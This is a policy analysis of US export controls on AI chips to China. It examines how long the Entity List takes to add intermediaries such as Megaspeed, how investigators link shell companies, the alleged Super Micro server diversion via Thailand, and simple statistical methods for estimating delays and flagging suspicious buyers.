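A Chinese company that can buy chips legally has less reason to pay a smuggler. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security began case-by-case review for the H200, a more capable chip than the H100. The bureau requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from the shipments, and buyers must screen the people who use the chips remotely. It kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China, which steers Chinese buyers towards direct sales that officials can see.

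The administration defends the policy mainly on grounds other than reduced smuggling, which would be a side benefit. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued that selling China advanced chips discourages Huawei and others from redoubling their efforts to catch up, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Trump's green light for Nvidia chip sales to China* (2025).

Commerce approved far more chips than Nvidia sold. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* reports that companies asked to ship 3.4 million advanced chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and Commerce approved 879,000, including some from Nvidia's rival AMD. By mid-May nobody had bought an H200, according to Brookings. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*.

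In the quarter ending 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that it has since stopped shipping them. Nvidia did not say how many chips it sold, but at $35,000 each, roughly the cost per chip in Lui's order, it would be about 68,000, or 8 percent of the number approved. The true figure could be quite different, because the revenue is not from H200s alone, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

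The main obstacle to large-scale H200 imports was Beijing, which wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because China had withheld approval, according to Reuters reporting in The Standard's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*. Several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

An H200 has the same processing performance as an H100 but more memory, so the waiting chips have almost as much computing power as Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. Legal sales could therefore replace smuggling on a large scale if Beijing allowed them, but they would also give China the computing power that the controls are meant to deny it.

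Critics doubt that the sales would bring much benefit. Stewart Baker, a former National Security Agency official, called the hope of keeping China dependent on American chips "a delusion". McGuire found it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the approved chips were for companies the Pentagon considers linked to the Chinese military.

So few legal chips reached China in 2026 that the year was a poor test of whether legal sales reduce smuggling. Even if they do, some buyers would still turn to smugglers, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain off limits to China and the H200 is a poor substitute for them. Military end users would also still need intermediaries. Legal sales might therefore leave BIS with fewer intermediaries to find, but a larger share of them would be buying for the customers it most wants to stop.

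## How long listing takes and which step takes the time

Advocates of faster listing and people who urge restraint disagree about which step takes the most time. If officials spend most of the time finding and investigating a company, a faster listing would rest on less evidence. Delay in voting or publishing would be much easier to cut.

The listing delay has four steps: detection, gathering enough evidence to propose a listing, the committee's decision, and publication. Dates for the first three are incomplete even for the best-known cases.

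| Company | Earliest known start | Press exposure | Listing | Time to listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed | Split from its Chinese parent, about March 2023 | October 2025 | 23 November 2026 | About 44 months |
| Nettrix | Formed some time after BIS listed Sugon in June 2019 | August 2024 | 25 March 2025 | Less than 69 months |
| Six Inspur subsidiaries | BIS listed the parent in March 2023 | None needed | 25 March 2025 | 24 months after the parent |
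| Sophgo | Press exposure | October 2024 | 16 January 2025 | About 3 months after exposure |

Only the Megaspeed row comes close to measuring a full listing delay. The other rows start from different events, so an average of the four would not be meaningful. Three of the four rows allow a comparison of how long BIS took once a company was in the news: about three months for Sophgo, eight for Nettrix and 13 for Megaspeed.

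### Megaspeed before the investigation

Megaspeed started as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025), which draws on a Bloomberg investigation, dates its split from 7Road to five months after the United States introduced its chip controls, or about March 2023. 7Road sold the subsidiary to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le. In November 2023 that company sold Megaspeed to a Singaporean shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, who later became its chief executive. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official cloud partner four days after the sale.

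Megaspeed International may have existed before the split, in which case the listing delay was longer than 44 months. BIS gives "7Road International Pte. Ltd." as another name for Megaspeed, which suggests that an existing company changed its name. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counts Megaspeed's imports from 2022, although that may only be the first year of records it searched.

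Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash at the end of 2023. By November 2025 it had imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, roughly 800 times that amount. More than half of the approximately 136,000 chips were from the Blackwell generation. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China* reports that Megaspeed committed in 2024 to buy $2 billion of Nvidia processors over the following year.

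Some of Megaspeed's money came from Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. Daily Sabah's *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at center of Nvidia crisis* reports that Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, lent to Megaspeed in 2024 through Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, and took all of Speedmatrix's business as collateral. The size of the loan is not public. Speedmatrix had assets of about $2.14 billion at the end of 2024.

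In September 2026, more than a year after the American end-use check, C4ADS reported that Megaspeed had a web of beneficial owners. Even after going through the corporate records, it said only that these owners "may have ties" to China. Nvidia had said that Megaspeed was owned and operated entirely outside China and had no Chinese shareholders. Both statements could be true, because the registered shareholder need not be the person who benefits from the company.

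### Where Megaspeed's 44 months went

The Commerce and Justice departments' joint statement of 16 November 2026 gives only a year, 2024, for the start of the inquiry. Detection therefore took 10 to 21 months, depending on when in 2024 the inquiry began. The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) reports that Commerce's own monitoring for chip diversion had picked up suspicious activity. IBTimes UK's *US Suspended Chip-Smuggling Probe* reports that Megaspeed had already begun importing billions of dollars' worth of equipment into Malaysia when the inquiry started.

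Getting from there to the on-site check of June 2025, when officials also interviewed the chief executive, took between 6 and 17 months.

Outsiders knew little about the investigation of Megaspeed. In October 2025, Republican Senator Tom Cotton's office released a letter in which he asked Commerce to investigate the company, which the department had already been investigating for at least nine months. Researchers who use the first press report as the date of detection would therefore date it far too late in Megaspeed's case and attribute the remaining delay to the wrong step.

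| Step | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | About March 2023 to some point in 2024 | 10 to 21 months |
| Evidence, up to the on-site check | 2024 to June 2025 | 6 to 17 months |
| Everything afterwards | June 2025 to 23 November 2026 | 17 months |

The last 17 months are in dispute. After the June check, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation. In late 2025 it asked BIS to pause its work, according to Business Today's *Nvidia intervened in US’ probe of Megaspeed chip smuggling case*. The article also reports that BIS made no further progress, although it had enough evidence to proceed. If this is right, at least 11 months passed after BIS had the evidence it needed.

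Prosecutors have reason to want an agency to hold off on a listing, since it can alert suspects, who may then destroy records or leave the country. That reason was weak in Megaspeed's case, because officials had already visited the company and questioned its chief executive in person.

Before the pause, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, had also been in contact with BIS staff and had asked to meet investigators. Some officials thought the transfer of the case was unusual and might have delayed efforts to stop shipments. The New York Times, whose reporting IBTimes UK relays, did not establish that Nvidia had improperly influenced the decision. Nvidia says it was only providing information and seeking guidance.

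Other agencies wanted a listing long before November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had favoured it for months while Commerce had not, according to Hindustan Times' *Maria Cantwell accuses Lutnick of delaying action*. IBTimes UK's *Scott Bessent Reportedly Presses Lutnick Over Nvidia Customer*, citing Axios, reports that White House and intelligence officials had pressed Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick since autumn 2025, and that people familiar with the discussions said he feared escalating trade tensions with China. It also reports that Commerce denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick about the company in the White House Situation Room.

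Bessent's list of agencies matters because adding a company needs only a majority of the committee. The Treasury votes only in some cases. If it voted on this one, State, Defense and the Treasury would have had three of the five votes. If it didn't, State and Defense would have needed Energy's support, since the Trade Representative has no seat. So if Bessent is right and the Treasury had a vote, Commerce could hold up the listing only by keeping the proposal from a vote or by not publishing the result. Commerce, which Bessent told CNBC "had the pen", could do either because it chairs the committee and publishes the rule.

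A lack of administrative capacity is a poor explanation for the wait to list a company. In August 2026, BIS published two rules that removed a Turkish company and two addresses of a Hong Kong firm from the Entity List, even though removals need a unanimous vote and additions need only a majority.

The delay probably let more chips through. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors, worth about $787 million, in November 2025, five months after Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list. These processors made up about a sixth of Megaspeed's known imports, and may have come from orders that server builders had already accepted. Bloomberg's analysis of trade records, cited by Business Today, also found that Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's inventory had missed 50,000 chips sold through hardware partners. Nvidia later said it had inspected more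 warehouses containing the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found there.

One supplier's decision therefore did not cut off the supply, even when that supplier was Nvidia. A listing in early autumn 2025 would also have bound every server builder and reseller. However, importing a chip into Malaysia is not diversion, and neither government has charged Megaspeed with diverting anything.

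### The rule of 23 November

Federal Register document 2026-23999 ended the wait by adding seven companies to the Entity List. *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, describes the rule in detail. The companies are Megaspeed International, Apex and Swiftdata in Singapore; Speedmatrix and MSFusion in Malaysia; Megaspeed (Thailand); and PT Megaspeed International, which BIS listed under Malaysia.

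The entries for Speedmatrix and PT Megaspeed International give the same three addresses, including unit B0342 in a shopping complex in Johor, and MSFusion's entry gives unit B0341. The Thai and Singaporean companies share the alias 7Road. Once BIS knew about Megaspeed, finding most of the related companies would have taken little extra work.

"PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian limited company, which may be why Malaysia said that only two of the three companies listed under Malaysia were Malaysian. The prefix does not prove where the company was registered, since all the addresses BIS gives for it are in Malaysia.

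BIS did not describe any transaction in the rule or explain how the seven companies are related. Alibaba calls the listing of Apex "erroneous", saying Apex has never diverted restricted chips, and says it will seek all legal avenues to protect its rights. Investigating a lender differs from investigating an intermediary because it involves tracing loans instead of servers. BIS may have spent the final year tracing loans, but nothing public shows that it did.

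Republican senator Pete Ricketts has proposed a bill that would force a listing decision within 30 days, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The committee must already vote within 30 days of the chair circulating a proposal. A new deadline would have changed the Megaspeed case only if it started when another agency proposed listing the company and also required Commerce to publish the result.

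### Successors, subsidiaries and new names

Nettrix is the best-known successor to a listed Chinese company. BIS listed Sugon, a supercomputer maker with military customers, in June 2019. Some of its former executives then formed Nettrix, which within six months was one of the largest Chinese makers of AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia, Intel and Microsoft did business with it legally under American law. BIS listed Nettrix in a rule issued on 25 March 2025 (Thompson Hine, *BIS Adds Over 80 Companies to Entity List*, 2025) because it had helped supply Sugon.

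Public sources do not give the month Nettrix was formed, so its listing delay can only be put at 69 months or less. Tom's Hardware suggested that Washington probably had not had time to vet such a new company. That could explain the first year, but it cannot explain the several years when Nettrix was one of the biggest firms in its industry and was run by former executives of a listed company.

Nettrix's six months of growth matter more than the 69 months before its listing, because a company that can grow that large in half a year will have bought a great deal before any realistic listing process ends, even one that takes a year. BIS would have had to act on who the founders were, before Nettrix had done much that officials could cite. Nettrix has also needed a licence for advanced AI chips since October 2022 because it is in China, so an earlier listing would have helped most before then.

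Subsidiaries, by contrast, are easy to detect. Inspur's were already known, and the law firm Fredrikson notes that BIS itself has faulted the Biden administration for leaving them off the list in 2023. Either BIS spent the 24 months making a case against each one, or the delay had no particular cause. While the Affiliates Rule is on hold, Biren, a Shanghai designer of AI chips that BIS listed with several subsidiaries in October 2023, can found more, and BIS would have to add each new one by name.

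Listing a new name for a company already on the list is a shorter process than listing the company for the first time. Each time Tenco, which was listed over electronics for Iranian weapons, took a new name, BIS only had to show that the name belonged to the company it had already listed, without proving again that the company was dangerous. The relevant delay for Tenco is therefore the time from each renaming to the amendment that followed, not the time since the company was formed.

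### Three months for Sophgo

The committee can move quickly, as it did with Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. In October 2024 news reports linked Sophgo to a TSMC-made chip that researchers had found inside a Huawei AI processor, and TSMC stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed Sophgo and related companies in a rule that took effect on 16 January 2025. The rule covered 16 companies, 14 under China and two under Singapore, and one of the reasons was a risk of diversion to Huawei, according to Thompson Hine (2025).

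Somebody outside government took a Huawei processor apart, and the chip inside could be matched to a customer's order at TSMC. Investigators of an ordinary reseller have no such physical evidence, because they cannot inspect a server that has gone to an unknown data centre in China. The case therefore suggests that evidence, decision and publication take at least about three months, even when the proof is good.

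The change of administration may also have played a part. The rule took effect four days before President Biden left office, when officials had a strong reason to finish pending work. BIS added no one in the two months that followed.

### What 25 years of listings can show

*Temporal Graph Theoretic Analysis of Geopolitical Dynamics in the U.S. Entity List* (Lei, Bai and colleagues, 2025) has the largest dataset on the Entity List. It divides 405 Federal Register notices published from 1997 onwards into 4,808 events, made up of 3,547 additions, 1,192 revisions and 69 removals. That is about one removal for every 51 additions and one revision for every three. A name change like Tenco's would count as a revision, so the number of revisions gives some idea of how much work BIS does to keep existing entries accurate.

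The researchers used a parser to extract the companies, their aliases and their addresses from the tables in each notice. For each company, a search then found the most relevant passages of the explanatory text, and a language model used them to identify the reason for the listing and the country whose capabilities the United States wanted to limit. The researchers call that country the "final target". They call the listed company's own country the "intermediate target" when BIS listed the company only for doing business with a listed party elsewhere.

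Evasion and supply-chain help were the reason for 34.6 percent of the listings, more than any other category. Applying that share to the additions would give about 1,200 parties, so listing intermediaries has always been a large part of the Entity List's purpose. Semiconductors and advanced computing made up 8.5 percent. Few of the intermediaries were in the places where AI chips now tend to go missing. Malaysia was the intermediate target in 1.5 percent of cases and Singapore in 1.3 percent.

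Lei and colleagues also found that listings aimed at Russia, Iran and China follow a cycle within presidential terms. Activity is low in the first year, rises through the second and third, and peaks towards the end. In their measure of activity, each listing's weight is the number of listings aimed at the same country in the previous four years. Four listings in quick succession after a long quiet period score 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, while four listings spaced more than four years apart score 0.

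This measure detects campaigns well but exaggerates them. Ten listings in a burst would score 45, over seven times the score for four. A plain count of listings per year might show a weaker cycle. The list was also small until about 2008, so the pattern rests mostly on four presidential terms. The war in Ukraine explains the huge rise in Russian listings during one of those terms.

The most recent term fits the pattern only partly. BIS added nobody between March and September 2025, during President Trump's first year back in office, as a cycle would predict. But in 2026, the second year, when activity should have been rising, BIS made no additions until 23 November. Even a weak cycle would mean that part of an intermediary's listing delay depends on when in a president's term officials detect it. A company they detect in an administration's first months could wait a year longer than an identical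 one they detect in its last months.

The dataset cannot be used to measure the listing delay because it records each event's date, company, two countries, reason and action, but not when the company was formed or when officials first suspected it. Researchers could add formation dates from company registers, starting with the roughly 1,200 evasion cases. This would give a usable distribution of delays instead of a few anecdotes, but it would still exclude companies that BIS has not listed.

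### Why the known delays look too short

An average of known listing delays covers only companies that BIS has already listed, and those are disproportionately the ones it caught quickly. For example, an intermediary formed since the chip controls began in October 2022 and listed by December 2026 can have a delay of at most 50 months. One that BIS will list after 80 months is not yet in the data.

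In statistical terms, a company that is known but not yet listed is a censored case. Its listing delay is at least as long as its current age, and an estimate of the delay should use that information. The standard way to do so is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial.

Suppose officials know of six intermediaries. They listed four after 14, 20, 36 and 60 months, and the other two are still unlisted after 24 and 30 months. At each listing, the method multiplies the share of companies still unlisted by the fraction of those under observation that were not listed at that point.

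| Month | Under observation | Listed | Share still unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 83% × 4/5 = 67% |
| 36 | 2 | 1 | 67% × 1/2 = 33% |
| 60 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

Only two companies are under observation at month 36, because the two unlisted ones drop out at months 24 and 30. The share still unlisted first falls below half at month 36, so the median delay is 36 months. Ignoring the unlisted companies would leave delays of 14, 20, 36 and 60 months, with a median of 28, which understates the delay by eight months. Treating the unlisted companies as though BIS had listed them today would also understate it, with a median of 27 months.

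With so few companies, one decision can change the estimated median a lot. If BIS listed the 24-month-old company a month from now, the median would fall from 36 months to 25. An estimate worth using in policy would need at least dozens of cases.

A Kaplan–Meier estimate would also need the unlisted companies to have the same prospects of being listed as the others, and that assumption probably fails. Commerce has held back more than 100 approved names for diplomatic reasons, so some known companies are waiting longer than the evidence against them would suggest. Other companies close before BIS reaches them and will never be listed. Counting a dissolved shell company as not yet listed treats it as if it could still be listed, although its owners may already be buying through another firm.

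Deciding which unlisted companies belong in the sample is also hard. Microblox, the laboratory equipment company linked to a listed one, was more than four years old and unlisted when Kharon examined it. Including it would increase the estimated time to listing, but Kharon did not show that it had bought restricted goods, so it may not belong on the list.

The largest group is the companies nobody has noticed. If a quarter of intermediaries come to light, as Epoch AI roughly guesses for chip diversion, the six in the example would represent 24. BIS would have listed four of the 24, or 17 percent, after 60 months. The median listing delay could not be calculated because most intermediaries would never be listed, and they would spend almost all of their time in the detection step.

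## Whether shell-company networks can be identified before the chips leave

If most intermediaries are never discovered, voting on and publishing listings faster would affect only a minority of them. To stop the rest, officials would have to identify them before they take delivery. Investigators outside government have become good at tracing diverted chips, but they mostly rely on records that exist only because the chips have already moved.

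### How investigators link companies

Investigators usually start with a company they already suspect and look for others that share something with it.

Analysts first have to establish which records refer to the same company. A Chinese firm has one official name in Chinese characters but may use several English versions. Its registration includes an 18-character code that stays the same when the name changes, so analysts match on the code where they can. WireScreen, which sells company data, uses the code to trace ownership among more than 20 million Chinese businesses.

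The code doesn't help with companies registered elsewhere, so investigators often rely on names instead. All Eyes on Wagner (2025), a group that investigates using public sources, found in trade data that Etron Vietnam sent chips to Suzhou Etron Technologies in China in July and October 2024. In all, the group traced six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060, to two Chinese companies. The shipments between the two Etron firms make it unlikely that they share a name by coincidence.

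Company registers usually give a firm's directors and registered office, while websites and order forms give phone numbers and email addresses. WireScreen advises investigators to compare these with a listed company's details and to check whether the new firm registered soon after the listing. Both checks would flag Microblox, which was founded at a listed company's address seven days after the listing.

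A match matters more when the shared detail is rare. If 2,000 companies use one formation agent's office and BIS has listed one of them, the address is almost no evidence against the other 1,999. A mobile number that only two companies have ever used is much stronger evidence.

Next, investigators follow the shares upward to find the beneficial owner. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* describes such a search in November 2026, in which C4ADS went through corporate filings. It found that RiCloud AI, a data-centre company in San Jose and one of Nvidia's "preferred partners", belonged to Yuxing InfoTech. Yuxing has its headquarters in Shenzhen, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned*. CBS News does not accuse RiCloud of wrongdoing, and a sale inside the United States needs no export licence. The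 search worked because the owners had not hidden their identity. C4ADS found only possible ties to China when it examined Megaspeed, which has layers of owners.

Trade records can show what the companies did with the goods. Data firms sell customs declarations from countries such as Vietnam and India. Each declaration typically lists the sender, the receiver, a description of the goods and their value. Investigators search the descriptions for chip names, then look for a company that appears as the buyer on one shipment and the seller on the next. This method fails if the smuggler describes the chips as something else. Chinese records are also patchy. Garcia (2022), who studied Chinese sales to Russia's defence industry for C4ADS, found signs that censorship of trade data was helping to hide those sales.

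Chinese public bodies publish notices of what they buy, so investigators can also trace chips back from the user. A notice lists the buyer, the supplier and often the chip model, but rarely how the supplier got the chip.

Payments can be the best evidence of whom an intermediary is buying for. Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. It had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China, according to IANS's *US busts China-linked AI chip smuggling ring worth $50 million* (2025). But outside investigators can't see bank records. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury, but they may know only that a customer is buying computers.

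### Passing suspicion through a graph

Analysts can combine these links in a graph, where each company is a point and each shared detail or transaction is a line between two points. A company directly linked to a listed company is the most suspect, and suspicion weakens with each further link.

Suppose the weight of each link between companies is the chance, judging by that link alone, that a company belongs to the same network as a known member. The weights here are invented. L is a listed Chinese company, so its score is 1. A is a Malaysian reseller that shares a director (0.5) and a phone number (0.4) with L. B has the same majority owner as A (0.6). C uses the same formation agent's office as A (0.1). D receives payments from A (0.3) and shares a director with B (0.5).

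To score a company, the analyst multiplies the weight of each of its links by the neighbour's score. This gives the chance that the link implicates the company. The company's score is the chance that at least one link does, which is 1 minus the chance that none do.

| Company | Calculation | Score | Score if BIS lists A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 − (1 − 0.5)(1 − 0.4) | 0.70 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 × 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
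| C | 0.1 × 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| D | 1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.70)(1 − 0.5 × 0.42) | 0.38 | 0.51 |

D has no direct link to the listed company, but two weak connections make it almost as suspicious as B. The method slightly overstates this because both connections run through A. If A is innocent, neither connection is a reason to suspect D, and accounting for that lowers D's score to 0.36. This double counting can be much worse in a graph with thousands of companies and many loops.

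If BIS had never listed L, a seller who relied on the public list would score all four companies in the example at zero. The 13-month pause in listings therefore weakened private screening too. BIS's own analysts could still start from the names that the committee had approved but Commerce had not published.

Megaspeed had a connection to Inspur, a listed company. Aivres, Inspur's former Silicon Valley office, exported Nvidia chips to two companies in Malaysia, and Tom's Hardware identifies one of them as Megaspeed. A graph that included sales would have put Megaspeed two steps from Inspur. But a sale is a weak connection, and every other Aivres customer would also be two steps away.

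### What public records have turned up

C4ADS applied several of these methods to AI chips in its September 2026 study. It found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025.

Two Hong Kong companies, Profit New Limited and ELB International Limited, were the dominant importers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Profit New traded $8.7 million in one day in March 2025, about 65 percent of the total. Some high-value entries listed no weight, insurance or freight cost, and their declared values were round numbers. Missing data might be a sign of false paperwork, but customs data is often incomplete for honest trade too. Vietnam also has chip-testing plants, so chips can pass through it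 for ordinary reasons.

At the price per chip in the Lui indictment, the $13.4 million in shipments that C4ADS counted would be about 380 H100s, less than 0.1 percent of Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025. C4ADS acknowledges that its figures almost certainly understate diversion, since it counted only chips that the documents name. This method can find only networks that put "H100" on a customs form, which larger or more careful networks probably don't do.

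The same study found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth about $1.7 million, between July 2025 and mid-January 2026. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* reports that buyers often included the chips in large orders for many products, and often bought through regional resellers that Nvidia had not authorised. For example, a state-owned telecommunications institute bought four A100s from Unigroup Guoxin, which was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

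Nvidia could legally sell A100s to China until the autumn of 2022, so the institute may have bought old stock in 2025, and its purchase does not prove smuggling that year. Some of the other examples do not show a completed purchase of restricted chips. Shanghai Maritime University had not yet awarded its tender, and the entry for Minzu University lists a facial-recognition server but no particular chip.

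In earlier work with The New York Times, C4ADS reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and found buyers that were on the Entity List. It also found a Vietnamese company that appeared to be importing servers with restricted chips from Taiwan. Used together, procurement documents can show purchases at one end of the route and customs data can show shipments in the middle.

In *Silicon Twist* (2022), Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used procurement records to study the Chinese military and found that most of the AI chips it ordered were American designs. The study predates the October 2022 controls, so it is better evidence of what the military wanted than of how intermediaries now supply it. Military buyers also have good reason to leave sensitive purchases out of public notices.

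WireScreen studied more recent military purchases and concluded that demand had persisted and the supply networks had adapted. It sells the software used to trace such networks, so it has an interest in that conclusion, though the C4ADS findings suggest the same.

### OBON and the audits that failed

The alleged diversion of Super Micro's servers is a better test of early detection, because the seller knew its customer's name and had many chances to check the customer. Prosecutors call the buyer "Company-1". People familiar with the matter identified it as OBON, of Bangkok, and said that some of the servers went to Alibaba, according to Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged OBON, and Alibaba denies any involvement.

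According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025. A shipping company allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

Fortune (2026) quotes a comment that Super Micro's compliance function apparently did not detect the scheme. Its staff did notice the customer, though. They intervened three times, by Bloomberg's account of the indictment:

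| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Quarter to June 2024 | Sales to Company-1 reach nearly $100 million |
| October 2024 | Super Micro audits the buyer and temporarily pauses shipments |
| April 2025 | Compliance staff pause shipments again but soon lift the hold |
| August 2025 | Super Micro orders another review, and Sun allegedly stages dummy servers |
| Days later | BIS asks for a hold on all shipments to Company-1 |
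| December 2025 | Commerce officials prepare an inspection, and the dummies allegedly come out again |
| March 2026 | Prosecutors unseal the indictment |

Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) explains how the defendants allegedly got past the reviews. Supermicro co-founder Wally Liaw and Steven Chang, a manager in Taiwan, worked to remove the holds. Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-centre space. Company-1 also paid for one auditor's entertainment during the August visit, according to Bloomberg.

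Since then, Sun has agreed to plead guilty, while Liaw has pleaded not guilty. If the allegations are true, the compliance team was right to suspect the customer but lacked the authority or independence to act. Company-1 was at one point Super Micro's 11th most profitable customer, so a permanent hold would have been expensive.

The auditors also seem to have accepted servers sitting in warehouses. That should have been a warning, because AI servers lose value quickly and an honest cloud company earns nothing from a server it isn't running. The dummies were physical replicas that did not work, so an auditor who asked to see them running would have discovered the deception immediately.

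### Working the power check

Super Micro could have checked whether Company-1 had enough power to run its servers. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion paid for about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s. At eight chips per server, that is 10,000 servers at an average of $250,000 each.

If a server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts and one with eight B200s about 14, the 10,000 servers, 5,000 of each type, would need 120 megawatts before cooling. If cooling and other losses add 30 percent, the total is 156 megawatts. By comparison, Bloomberg Law's *Thai Data Center Project Gets Record $880 Million Loan* (2026) reports that Thailand's largest data-centre loan went to a 100-megawatt campus.

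OBON's announced plans were much smaller. In May 2024, the data-centre operator OneAsia said OBON would install "multiple 4K supercomputing clusters" of H100 servers at its site in northern Bangkok (OneAsia, 2024). If "4K" means about 4,000 chips, each cluster would have about 500 servers and need about 5 megawatts. This estimate is consistent with *OBON partners with OneAsia for AI initiative in Bangkok, Thailand* (Saputra, 2024), which describes a "multi-megawatt" contract.

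The table applies the average price and a range of 10 to 14 kilowatts per server to three stages of the alleged scheme. It leaves out cooling.

| Sales to Company-1 | Servers | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly $100 million, quarter to June 2024 | About 400 | 4 to 6 megawatts |
| $510 million, late April to mid-May 2025 | About 2,000 | 20 to 29 megawatts |
| $2.5 billion, 2024 to 2025 | About 10,000 | 100 to 140 megawatts |

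The early sales would have passed the power check, since they fit roughly into a single cluster at a site that OBON had publicly announced. The check would have become useful only as the orders added up. By May 2025, the chips bought in one burst of about three weeks needed as much power as four to six clusters, on top of OBON's earlier purchases. According to prosecutors, Company-1 did not have the capacity to store or use what it was buying.

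The power check requires the seller to keep a running total of a customer's orders and to verify the customer's claims with an independent source. A seller that looked at each order separately might have approved them all, and the false leases would have fooled anyone who relied on the customer's paperwork. Confirmation from the landlord or the electricity supplier would have been harder to fake. However, OBON could have claimed that it was reselling servers to other data centres. A person familiar with Siam AI, a Thai cloud company, told Bloomberg that OBON was one of its suppliers. The seller would then have had to count the power available to OBON's customers too.

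Siam AI also shows how a graph can make a company look suspicious because of its connections. Its chief executive, Ratanaphon Wongnapachant, previously ran OBON, and a Bloomberg reporter found Siam AI listed in the lobby directory at OBON's official address. Siam AI denies any part in smuggling and says it does not share an office with OBON. A program that scored companies by the directors and addresses they share with suspected firms would rate Siam AI as high-risk, even though one would also expect these links if an executive had left to start a new company.

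### A property company that bought chips

Some front companies appear to be in a business that gives them no obvious reason to buy AI chips. The Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announced charges against four people in a case involving Janford Realtor, a Tampa property company. Fortune (2025) reports that two of them, Mathew Ho and Tony Li, owned and controlled Janford, and that prosecutors say orders ran through it and another American company. The chips allegedly went to China through Malaysia and Thailand starting in September 2023, according to 256 Today's *Huntsville man arrested in scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*. Epoch AI lists the case as an alleged diversion of 400 A100s.

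Any seller could have asked why Janford, an estate agent, needed chips for training AI models. But prosecutors allege that Brian Raymond, who supplied some of the chips through his technology company, was part of the scheme. Maruccia reports in *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China* that Raymond's company received $2 million from Janford and that payments to sellers came from wire transfers that began in China. A distributor that sold to Raymond would have seen an ordinary technology business and might never have heard of Janford.

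A buyer's unrelated line of business can also have an innocent explanation. Agencia Comercial Spirits, a RiCloud customer, is a small whisky importer that moved into AI in 2025 and has since committed to data-centre deals worth up to $598 million. A rule that flagged every buyer with an unrelated history would flag this company, along with many others that changed direction during the AI boom.

### How often a warning would be right

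Most buyers are honest, so even a good warning sign will usually flag more honest buyers than dishonest ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 buyers are intermediaries diverting chips, and a warning sign flags 80 percent of them and 5 percent of the honest buyers. It would flag 80 intermediaries and 495 of the 9,900 honest buyers, so 14 percent of the flagged buyers would be diverting chips.

A second signal of the same quality helps a lot if it is independent of the first. Among the companies the first signal flagged, the second also flags 64 of the 80 intermediaries but only about 25 of the 495 honest companies. Of the companies flagged by both signals, 72 percent are intermediaries.

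| Rule | Intermediaries caught | Honest companies flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Either of two signals | 96 | 965 | 9% |
| Both signals | 64 | 25 | 72% |

Suppose 1 percent of buyers are intermediaries, and each of two independent signals flags 80 percent of intermediaries but only 5 percent of honest companies. One flag raises the chance that a buyer is an intermediary from 1 percent to about 14 percent, and a second raises it to about 72 percent. Weaker signals help much less. If 80 percent of intermediaries are recently formed but so are 30 percent of honest buyers, a recent formation date raises the chance from 1 percent to only 2.6 percent.

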